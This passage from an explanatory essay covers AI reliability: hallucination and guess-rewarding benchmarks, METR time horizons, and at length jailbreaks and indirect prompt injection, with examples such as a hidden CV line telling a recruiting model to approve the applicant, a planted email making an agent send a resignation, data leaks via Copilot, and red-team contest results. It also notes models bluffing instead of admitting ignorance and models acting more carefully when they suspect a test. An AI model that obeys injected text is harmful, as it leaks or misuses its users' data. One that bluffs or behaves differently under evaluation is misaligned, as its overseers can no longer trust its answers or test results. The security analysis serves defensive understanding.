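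Some models seem to have kept failing the original question even after it became famous. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now handle it, but TechRadar found that GPT-5.5 still recommended walking, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini and Grok mentioned the car, but Grok added that the question had become a popular test, so earlier exposure to the question may partly explain its success. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* reports a later poll in which 22 models recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

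Defenders of the models also point out that people make systematic mistakes. Opper paid a polling service to put the car wash question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said to drive. Wunderlich had expected a far higher figure. Some respondents probably tapped a button without reading, but many seem to have meant "walk". A random tap is right half the time, so random tapping could explain all the wrong answers only if 57% of the sample had done it, which seems unlikely.

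In some well-known visual illusions, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, but nobody concludes that this person can't reason about length. Systematic simple errors therefore don't always show an inability to reason. Models and people may still fail for different reasons. Someone who has understood the car wash question will probably not fail on the tyre question five minutes later, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell by more than half when the same instructions appeared in a longer prompt.

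### Hallucination and the reward for guessing

Hallucination can look like a worse failure of intelligence, because a sensible person usually knows when they don't know something. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucination without assuming that models reason badly. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pre-training. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only if it learned them from the training text. The researchers show mathematically that if a base model fits its training text well, its error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should invent an answer for at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains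 no errors.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the tests that developers compete on discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so admitting ignorance scores the same as being wrong. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each of 100 questions. Guessing every time earns ten points on average and produces about 90 false statements, while always saying "I don't know" earns no points. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

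They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" scores zero. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

points from answering. This is above zero only if *p* is above 0.75. At 60% confidence the model loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and at 90% it gains 0.6. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but by its own formula a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of 67%.)

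Under the usual scoring, then, guessing is the best policy for any test taker, however intelligent. A wrong birthday shows that the model lacks a fact and that its training rewarded bluffing, and neither is a failure of reasoning. But when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it ignored the instruction and gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Earlier work they cite found that numbers inside a model help predict whether its answer is right, which suggests that models often have information about their own uncertainty and don't use it.

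In November 2025, two months after the paper, Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a test scored from −100 to 100 that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Even the best models scored only slightly above zero at launch (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro soon led with 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a positive score. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 33 by about April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra first with 44 in about September. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon still scores 54 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

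The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. In the October ranking, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. A low rate does not by itself show that a model is accurate, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

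If the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the published figures show how often two leading models bluff. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22 questions in every 100. This means it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59 in 100 and wrong on fewer than five. With no penalty for errors, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 59. With Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 3 points per error, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45, though Fable 5.1 might decline more often if the instructions stated that penalty. The most knowledgeable model still bluffs a great deal, but the Gemini models show that language models can bluff much less.

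### Why users may not care about the explanation

The critics can still fairly reply that someone who relies on a model needs it to be right, and that it doesn't help them if the model had the ability but failed to use it. Wunderlich thinks a model that is right only sometimes is the most dangerous kind to build on, because it can pass a company's checks and then fail in use.

Small error rates also compound, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and permanent, but real agents can notice and fix some of theirs. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten does as well as one that gets 99.9% of steps right. Checking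 work therefore matters as much as avoiding errors, and models that overlook a missing car may also overlook their own mistakes.

METR's time horizons directly measure how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them more reliably. METR reports horizons for both 50% and 80% success, and the 80% horizon is always much shorter.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
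| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | about 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | about 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours | about 3 hours | at least 5 |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from METR's older set of tasks. On the newer set, METR found that its 50% horizon was 11% longer. In March, METR corrected the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 down to about 12 hours. The 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is second-hand, from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which took it from a post by Ethan Mollick.

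Dependable performance has clearly improved. The 80% horizon went from 37 seconds to 27 minutes in under three years, and then grew about sevenfold by the time METR tested Mythos Preview. The sevenfold rise may be the more impressive part. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks which take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

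It is unclear whether the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is closing. It widened from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have narrowed it, but its 50% horizon is only a lower bound. If the true figure is about 33 hours, the ratio between the two horizons is the same as for Opus 4.5. METR describes the long-run trends at 50% and 80% as very similar, which implies a fairly steady ratio. The two estimates also depend on each other, because both come from a single two-parameter curve. A METR note (2026) by one of the method's main developers explains that improvement on long tasks can flatten a model's curve and so lower its 80% horizon. That may be why Opus 4.5 had a slightly shorter 80% horizon than the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (27 minutes against 32), even though its 50% horizon was the longest METR had then published.

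A model with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed third. Users could safely hand over the reliable third if they knew which tasks were in it, but simple errors make this hard to judge, because a task's difficulty for a person is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

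Performance on real work may be improving more slowly than these figures suggest. In a November 2026 post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data OpenAI had released about its own staff's use of AI. The length of real research tasks that models could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Naam attributes the gap to the benchmarks' bias toward tidy tasks that a program can grade.

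Even 80% is a low standard for much paid work. The METR note says that a success rate of 98% or more is needed to make automation worthwhile for some tasks where mistakes are costly and hard to spot. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. The note estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty. METR's original collection had only about 170 tasks.

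## Why models can be tricked into misbehaving or leaking private data

A model's average success rate doesn't show how it behaves when someone is trying to make it fail. A model that handles 99.9% of emails properly is fairly dependable with ordinary emails, but an attacker will look for an email in the other 0.1%, and can then send it to everyone who uses the same model.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

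Attacks on models differ in who carries them out and whom they harm. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules. In a direct prompt injection, the user types something that overrides the instructions of the business running the chatbot. Marcus and Hamiel's *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* describes how a software developer got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar.

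In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes something that the model later reads while doing a task for the victim. The attacker may have no access to the system. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in her CV telling the model to approve her for interview. The attack can succeed without any mistake by the recruiter, who may never find out about it.

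Writers don't use these terms consistently. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that many people now use "prompt injection", a term he coined, to mean jailbreaking. He says developers who make this mistake often ignore prompt injection because they don't care if a chatbot embarrasses its maker. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the term as manipulation by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes the car buyer. The critics' complaint combines both problems, since jailbreaks mostly explain why models misbehave for their own users, and indirect injection mostly explains why they leak their users' private data.

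### One stream of tokens

The NCSC explained the cause in December 2025 by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Suppose a website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor can then type something that the database treats as part of the command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately. The database only ever looks up what is in the surname slot, whatever it says. According to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, such attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare. (He is the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, and the agency doesn't publish his full name.)

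A language model does not keep instructions separate from data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the model reads all become a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'" and concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

Although nothing in a language model's design enforces a boundary between instructions and data, a model may still be able to learn to respect one nearly all the time. The design doesn't enforce English grammar either, and the leading models hardly ever break it. But an attacker can gain a great deal by finding the rare document whose instructions a model obeys, while nobody gains much from finding a rare grammatical mistake.

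Models also have a problem that databases don't. A surname in a database is never a command, but users often want a model to follow instructions in a document, such as a manual for setting up a printer. Willison points out that following written instructions is what makes these systems useful. A developer therefore can't train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because whether the model should follow one depends on what the user wanted. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher, told *Fortune* that it was still unclear whose instructions these systems should follow (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

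Developers label the text a model reads, using markers that separate the user's messages from web pages and other material. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how these labels affect models. The researchers put identical passages under different labels and trained simple classifiers to tell, from the numbers inside a model, which label a passage had. Since the passages were identical, the classifiers could only learn the effect of the label. When the models were then given text that sounded like a user but was labeled as outside material, the classifiers mostly identified it as the user's. Inside the model, the way a text sounded mattered more than its label. The more a model confused outside text with the user's, the more often attempts to manipulate it succeeded.

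Outsiders can run this test only on models whose internal numbers they can read, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial systems. Still, the test shows that labelling text is a much weaker protection than a parameterised query, because a database always treats whatever fills the slot as data, while a model only tends to treat text as its label indicates.

### Why a trained refusal isn't a rule

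Post-training makes a model much more likely to refuse certain requests, but it doesn't install a condition that the model has to check. A cash machine does have such a condition in its program, so if its daily limit is £300, it won't give out £400, however good the customer's reasons are.

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that these refusals are shallow in two ways. First, training makes the unwanted ability harder to reach but doesn't remove it. He cites research showing that post-training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, and that a little further training, sometimes even on harmless examples, can undo the refusals. Second, models learn to refuse only requests like those in their training examples, and may not recognise a dangerous request that looks very different.

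Developers also train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can conflict. Millière thinks the attacks that are hardest to prevent exploit such conflicts. In his view, a standard model has no process for weighing one aim against another, so the wording of the request determines which one it follows. Companies can train a model to resist each attack they discover, but they will always be reacting to new ones.

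Repeated attempts make models easier to trick. If a model refuses a forbidden request 99.9% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times will probably get through at least once. An attacker can usually see which attempt worked, whereas a model that solves a maths problem on one of many attempts often can't identify the right answer. Companies can limit attempts by closing accounts, and CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection* reports that firms such as Anthropic say they combat jailbreaks with account monitoring and other detection tools outside the model, not with safeguards inside it.

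Reasoning models can consider a request before answering it, but written reasoning isn't enough by itself to prevent manipulation. Millière accepts that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4 on a standard test. But he found that DeepSeek's R1 could raise a safety concern in its reasoning and then comply anyway. In other cases it refused in its final answer after giving the harmful information in its reasoning. R1 was released in early 2025, so these examples don't show how well later models use their reasoning to resist manipulation.

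### When private data can leak

A jailbroken chatbot can't reveal a user's emails if it has no access to them. Willison identified three conditions that together allow an attacker to steal data through an AI agent:

- the agent can read private data,
- it also reads text that an attacker could have written, and
- it has some way to send information out.

An assistant that summarises public news pages can be misled, but it has no private data to leak. One that reads only files its owner wrote never sees an attacker's text. Many useful assistants, though, meet all three conditions: they can see private data, they read text an attacker could have written, and they can send information out. An email assistant meets the first two as soon as it can read the inbox, because anyone can send its owner an email. The third is easy to meet by accident, since even opening a web address can pass information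 to whoever runs the site.

By June 2025 Willison could name 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including products from Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic. The companies promptly fixed almost all of the older cases, usually by closing the route by which data could leave, which left the model as easy to mislead as before.

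One of the 2025 cases involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that an outsider with no access to Copilot could make it leak the company's internal data without its user clicking on anything. Microsoft already had a classifier to detect prompt injection, a filter on Copilot's output and restrictions on what its window could load, but together they didn't prevent the leak.

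Copilot had permission to read everything it leaked, so a conventional check on who may open which file would have found nothing wrong. (Models can also leak text they memorised in training, and researchers in earlier years got several of them to repeat passages of it.)

### What each defence can guarantee

Defences differ most in whether they make an attack less likely or make some kind of damage impossible.

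| Defence | What it guarantees | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank instructions by source | Nothing, though it makes obeying an intruder less likely | The attack doesn't resemble the training examples |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Nothing, though it stops many familiar attempts | The text looks like ordinary correspondence |
| Limited permissions | The agent can't do what other software forbids | The attacker needs only permitted actions |
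| Keeping untrusted text away from decisions | Outside text can't choose the agent's actions | Outside text can still supply false information |

Models can be trained to rank instructions by source, putting the developer's above the user's and the user's above anything in a web page or document. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the first version of this training, in 2024, taught GPT-3.5 three levels of authority using artificial conflicts between them. The 2026 work uses five levels and penalises a breach of the top level most heavily. It also has to avoid over-refusal, in which a model trained to be suspicious turns down legitimate requests. The ranking is a learned tendency, like the refusals, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that models trained this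 way can still give too much weight to the lower-ranked request.

A filter is a separate program, often another model, that inspects text before the agent reads it. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the tricks that con artists use on employees. Even for a more sophisticated filter, detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. Willison is suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, since 95% is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

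Ordinary software enforces limits on an agent's permissions, so these limits can guarantee that the agent won't take certain actions. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to fool the worker sometimes, so its computer system caps the refund. Similarly, an agent without permission to send email can't send any, no matter what it has read. David C recommends putting most of the effort into such safeguards, and says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. In August 2026 Willison (2026) agreed with another researcher that agents that might attract an attack are only safe to run in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) with restricted network access.

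The guarantee is only as good as the list of permissions. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security guidance project OWASP. Fogel said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, because they already allowed everything the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's output had changed the limits of its sandbox. He also discussed Meta's rule that an agent should meet at most two of Willison's three conditions unless a person approves its actions. Fogel called this a helpful rule of thumb but not a complete defence, since some attacks need only two. For example, an agent that can't send anything out can still delete files.

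When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, OpenAI's software may block the transfer or show the user the information and ask for confirmation. Asking for confirmation works if the user reads the message, but Marcus and Hamiel describe programmers approving a stream of proposed changes so quickly that they could easily miss a malicious one.

The last kind of defence comes closest to a parameterised query. One model could receive only the user's request and plan the steps, while a second model with no tools reads the incoming emails and returns a single item, such as the date of a meeting. Nothing in an email can add a step to the plan. David C credits researchers at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major designs of this general kind, in 2025. He also quotes a rule from an online discussion that a model should have only a party's privileges while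 it processes that party's text.

These designs don't ensure that the information is true. An attacker can still send an email with the wrong date, just as he could deceive a human secretary. The separation also breaks down when the plan has to depend on the email, as when the user says "do whatever my landlord's email asks". People mostly want agents for open-ended tasks like this, which is probably the main reason such designs haven't replaced the weaker defences.

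### OpenAI's view that the problem will last

Two weeks after the NCSC's post, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and says that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes guarantees "challenging". The admission is credible because OpenAI sells the product, which gave it an obvious reason to say the opposite.

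OpenAI still expects to reduce the risk. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack its own agent. The attacking model can test an attack in a simulator and revise it based on how the agent responds. Whenever it finds a new type of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it. In one test, a planted email caused an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that after an update the agent detected the attempt and asked the user what to do.

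The Decoder objects to comparing prompt injection with scams. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has a duty to fix, and that the comparison shifts responsibility to users. The point about responsibility is fair, since OpenAI does advise users to limit the accounts an agent is logged in to and to avoid vague requests. But the comparison may still be accurate, because a technical flaw can resemble gullibility in its effects.

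### Whether being fooled shows a lack of intelligence

Marcus links manipulation to his view of what language models are. In *LLMs amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones*, he describes agents that are easily jailbroken and "excel at mimicry" but can't evaluate the consequences of their actions. He and Hamiel say the dealership's chatbot agreed to the one-dollar sale because it didn't understand economics or its owner's interests.

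*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the researcher Barath Raghavan, compares models with a drive-through worker, who won't hand over the money in the till just because a customer asks. People judge a request by who is making it and what is normal in the situation, and they pause when something feels wrong. According to the essay, models reduce all of this to similarity between texts, and flattery or false urgency that "wouldn't fool a third-grader" can work on them.

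The usual reply is that intelligent people get fooled too. Schneier and Raghavan themselves describe a man who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. Millière compares attacks on models with social engineering, which sets an employee's duty to help against the duty to protect information. But he thinks people are generally much harder to fool, because they can stop and think about which duty matters more, at least when they aren't tired or rushed.

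That difference is real, but the kind of trick also matters. A model that sells a car for a dollar has missed something absurd, as has one that recommends walking to the car wash, and this is reasonable evidence of poor judgement. A model that acts on a plausible forged email has made a mistake that a competent accountant might also make. OpenAI says attackers have had to move from blunt commands to plausible stories because newer models ignore the blunt commands. If that is right, models have improved at resisting the tricks that best test judgement, though OpenAI has an interest in saying so.

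In two of these cases, the failure looks more like unreliable use of an ability than the lack of one. Schneier and Raghavan note that a chatbot will correctly say no if someone describes the restaurant and asks whether the worker should hand over the money, but it doesn't reliably apply that judgement when it is the one serving the customer. In Ye and colleagues' study, the labels were in the input, but models gave more weight to style. Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection "unsolvable" at one point, but later admit that nobody knows how much of it is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them.

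Robustness can also change when a model's ability doesn't. Taking away an agent's permission to send email makes it safer without changing the model. A better model that is harder to fool can still be more dangerous if it is given access to more accounts.

The fact that newer models can still be manipulated also doesn't show that they are no more intelligent than GPT-4, for a simpler reason. GPT-4 was manipulable in March 2023 and its successors still are, but models can share a weakness without reasoning equally well, just as two people can fall for the same scam without being equally good at mathematics. Manipulation is evidence about progress only if we compare how easily each model can be fooled. Critics who count gullibility as a lack of intelligence would also have to count any gain in resistance as a gain in intelligence.

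Critics can use part of this argument to support their own case, though. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human worker. If resistance does come with intelligence, then a model that proves new theorems but still falls for a crude trick lacks some of the general intelligence its makers claim for it. That is a good argument against calling such a model AGI, a label Marcus disputes, but it is not evidence that progress has plateaued.

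## How much harder models have become to trick

Testing whether models have become harder to fool requires running the same attacks on each model and counting how many work. The broadest comparison of this kind is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by Gray Swan, an American company that sells AI security testing and protection. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them, and keep the test items private to keep them out of training data. Many of the attacks come from 19 public contests held since September 2024, in which people win prizes for breaking models without knowing which ones they are attacking.

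### The gap between the best and worst models

The tracker's test of indirect prompt injection measures how often at least one of 15 attacks hijacks an agent. iAfrica, a news site that drew on a TechCrunch report, gives three of the rates below, and *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, from the Bulgarian news site Fakti, gives the one for Kimi. The last column shows the chance of success per attack that would produce each rate if all 15 attacks were independent and equally likely to work.

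| Model | Hijacked within 15 attacks | Equivalent chance per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | 17.4% |

Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. In the last column, an attack on Nemotron is over 100 times as likely to work as one on Argon, so general claims about how easy AI is to hijack mean little unless they specify the model.

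Two other benchmarks measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. They were 2.3% and 3.3% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. According to iAfrica, the tracker also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

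Gray Swan has a commercial interest in these results because it sells protection for AI models. On 2 December it added a prompt-injection result for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", after its own product. It publishes an independence policy, and says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the benchmarks and came last on prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have earned it favourable treatment. But a bad score for an unprotected model could also help Gray Swan sell protection, and outsiders can't check private test items. The large differences between models are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

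### What a small rate adds up to

In Gray Swan's contest of 16–27 November 2026, 4,508 entrants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or on 2.8% of attempts. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest.

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, also applies to attacks. Even at a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, an attacker has about a 4% chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts and about a 26% chance in 100. At 11.4% per attempt, the chance in 15 attempts is about 84%.

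Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can err in either direction. It overestimates the chance of success when an attacker keeps repeating an idea that the model resists, or when some situations are much easier to attack than others. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, 0.2% of single attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, as did 2.0% of series of 15 attacks. If the attacks had been independent, about 3% of the series would have succeeded.

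Automated attackers also repeat themselves. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden with two attack tools and one small model. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. When the researchers retrained the model on each collection, the larger one gave the weaker defence. New attacks hijacked the model trained on it in up to 19 of 40 especially vulnerable tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller collection. The sample is small, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools had mostly found a few tricks and reworded them.

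The formula's estimate is too low when attackers learn from each refusal. Cisco tested 15 commercial models from five developers, first with single messages and then with conversations that averaged just under five messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives some of the success rates. The "if independent" column shows the rate expected if each message in an average conversation were a separate try.

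| Model | Single message | Conversation, if independent | Conversation, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | about 16% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | about 12% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | about 62% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | about 86% | 88.3% |

Against Claude, the conversations succeeded no more often than separate attempts would have, while against GPT-5.4 they succeeded twice as often. The comparison is rough, because conversations differ in length and the two stages may not have been equally demanding. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, 64.9% of single messages succeeded but only 30.9% of conversations did. Cisco calls all of this prompt injection, though many of the attacks it describes are closer to jailbreaks.

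The attacker's skill also matters. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 entrants in Gray Swan's November contest broke any model. If each attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have had only about a 6% chance of failing every time. Many entrants may have given up after a few messages, but the successful ones averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that a minority were skilled. Andy Zou of Gray Swan says in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of attacks that work on one model also work on others. An average rate therefore understates the danger from a skilled attacker and overstates it from a beginner.

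### Whether attacks work less often than they did

The contests alone don't show much improvement. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) ran one with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which people made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 models. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, not far above the 2.8% of November 2026. These similar rates are weak evidence of a plateau, because the two contests had different models, targets and entrants, and an average includes the weak models as well as the strong ones.

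On Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* for the 2025 contest, the 14 worst models had attack success rates between 2.99% and 6.48%. By November 2026 the worst model was at 11.4%, more than three times the 2025 average, and the best was at 0.3%, less than a tenth of that average. The best models have become much harder to break, but developers keep releasing new models that are easy to break.

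Comparisons of successive models on the same attacks show the improvement more directly. On the benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 situations where Opus 5 scored 2.0%, its predecessor Claude Opus 4.8 gave way in 5.5% of series of 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. OpenAI has also reported progress. In July 2026 it described GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack its other models while they train to resist. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often on a test of direct prompt injection as GPT-5.5, which was four months older. These comparisons measure gains over months, and none of them includes GPT-4.

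No model yet withstands every attack. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reported that every system in the 2025 contest failed at least once. In a later contest, entrants had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models and broke all of them. The paper on that contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose own models failed.

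### The price of a reusable jailbreak

A success rate doesn't measure how much work an attack takes. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tried to measure that work in July 2026. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), defines a universal jailbreak as one that gets a model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or hacking. An attacker who finds one can reuse it.

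FAR.AI's researchers collected more than 60 publicly known techniques and ran 1,500 combinations of them against each of four leading models. A program assembled 1,000 of the combinations at random, and experts guided the other 500.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided search | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
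| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

If each combination counts once, 77% of the expert-guided combinations worked on Grok 4.5, against about 6% of the random ones. That makes it more impressive that the same expertise produced no successes on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI spent $14,200 without success, so that figure is a lower bound on the cost of this method and doesn't apply to new techniques. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, not a ceiling, because everything in the test was already public. It also notes that an attacker refused by one model can move to another. On that reasoning, someone who wants dangerous information only has to pay what it costs to trick the weakest model that can supply it. But a thief who wants a particular company's emails has to fool whichever model that company uses.

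### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI published safety results for two new models on 7 October in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and 鲍 reports the figures in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Sol scored 99.99% and Luna 99.79% on a test of whether a model follows the instruction with higher authority when instructions conflict. On indirect prompt injection, they scored 97.13% and 95.80%. Both also resisted jailbreaks spread over several messages better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, however many attempts OpenAI allowed the attacker.

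The 97.13% matters more for anyone whose agent reads email. If the 2.87% failure rate is per attack, at least one of 15 independent attacks would succeed about 35% of the time. Comparing this with Gray Swan's 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon doesn't show that Google is far ahead, because OpenAI uses attacks from GPT-Red, which may be harder. Each company chooses its own attacks, so its scores are useful mainly for comparing its new models with its old ones.

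OpenAI also noted, about some other tests in the same release, that smarter models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and sometimes mistake an obstacle in the test for a prompt injection. A model that behaves more carefully when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) distinguishes between measures taken in training, safeguards that run while the model answers, and monitoring of accounts after release. It assesses resistance to jailbreaks separately for hacking and for chemical and biological harm, and considers how severe a jailbreak is as well as whether it works. Google had good reason to consider severity, because FAR.AI had found hundreds of reusable jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro that summer.

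Defences that hold against a fixed set of attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt to them, so a good score on a developer's own benchmark is closer to a minimum requirement than to a guarantee that a model is hard to trick.

### Better models or better filters

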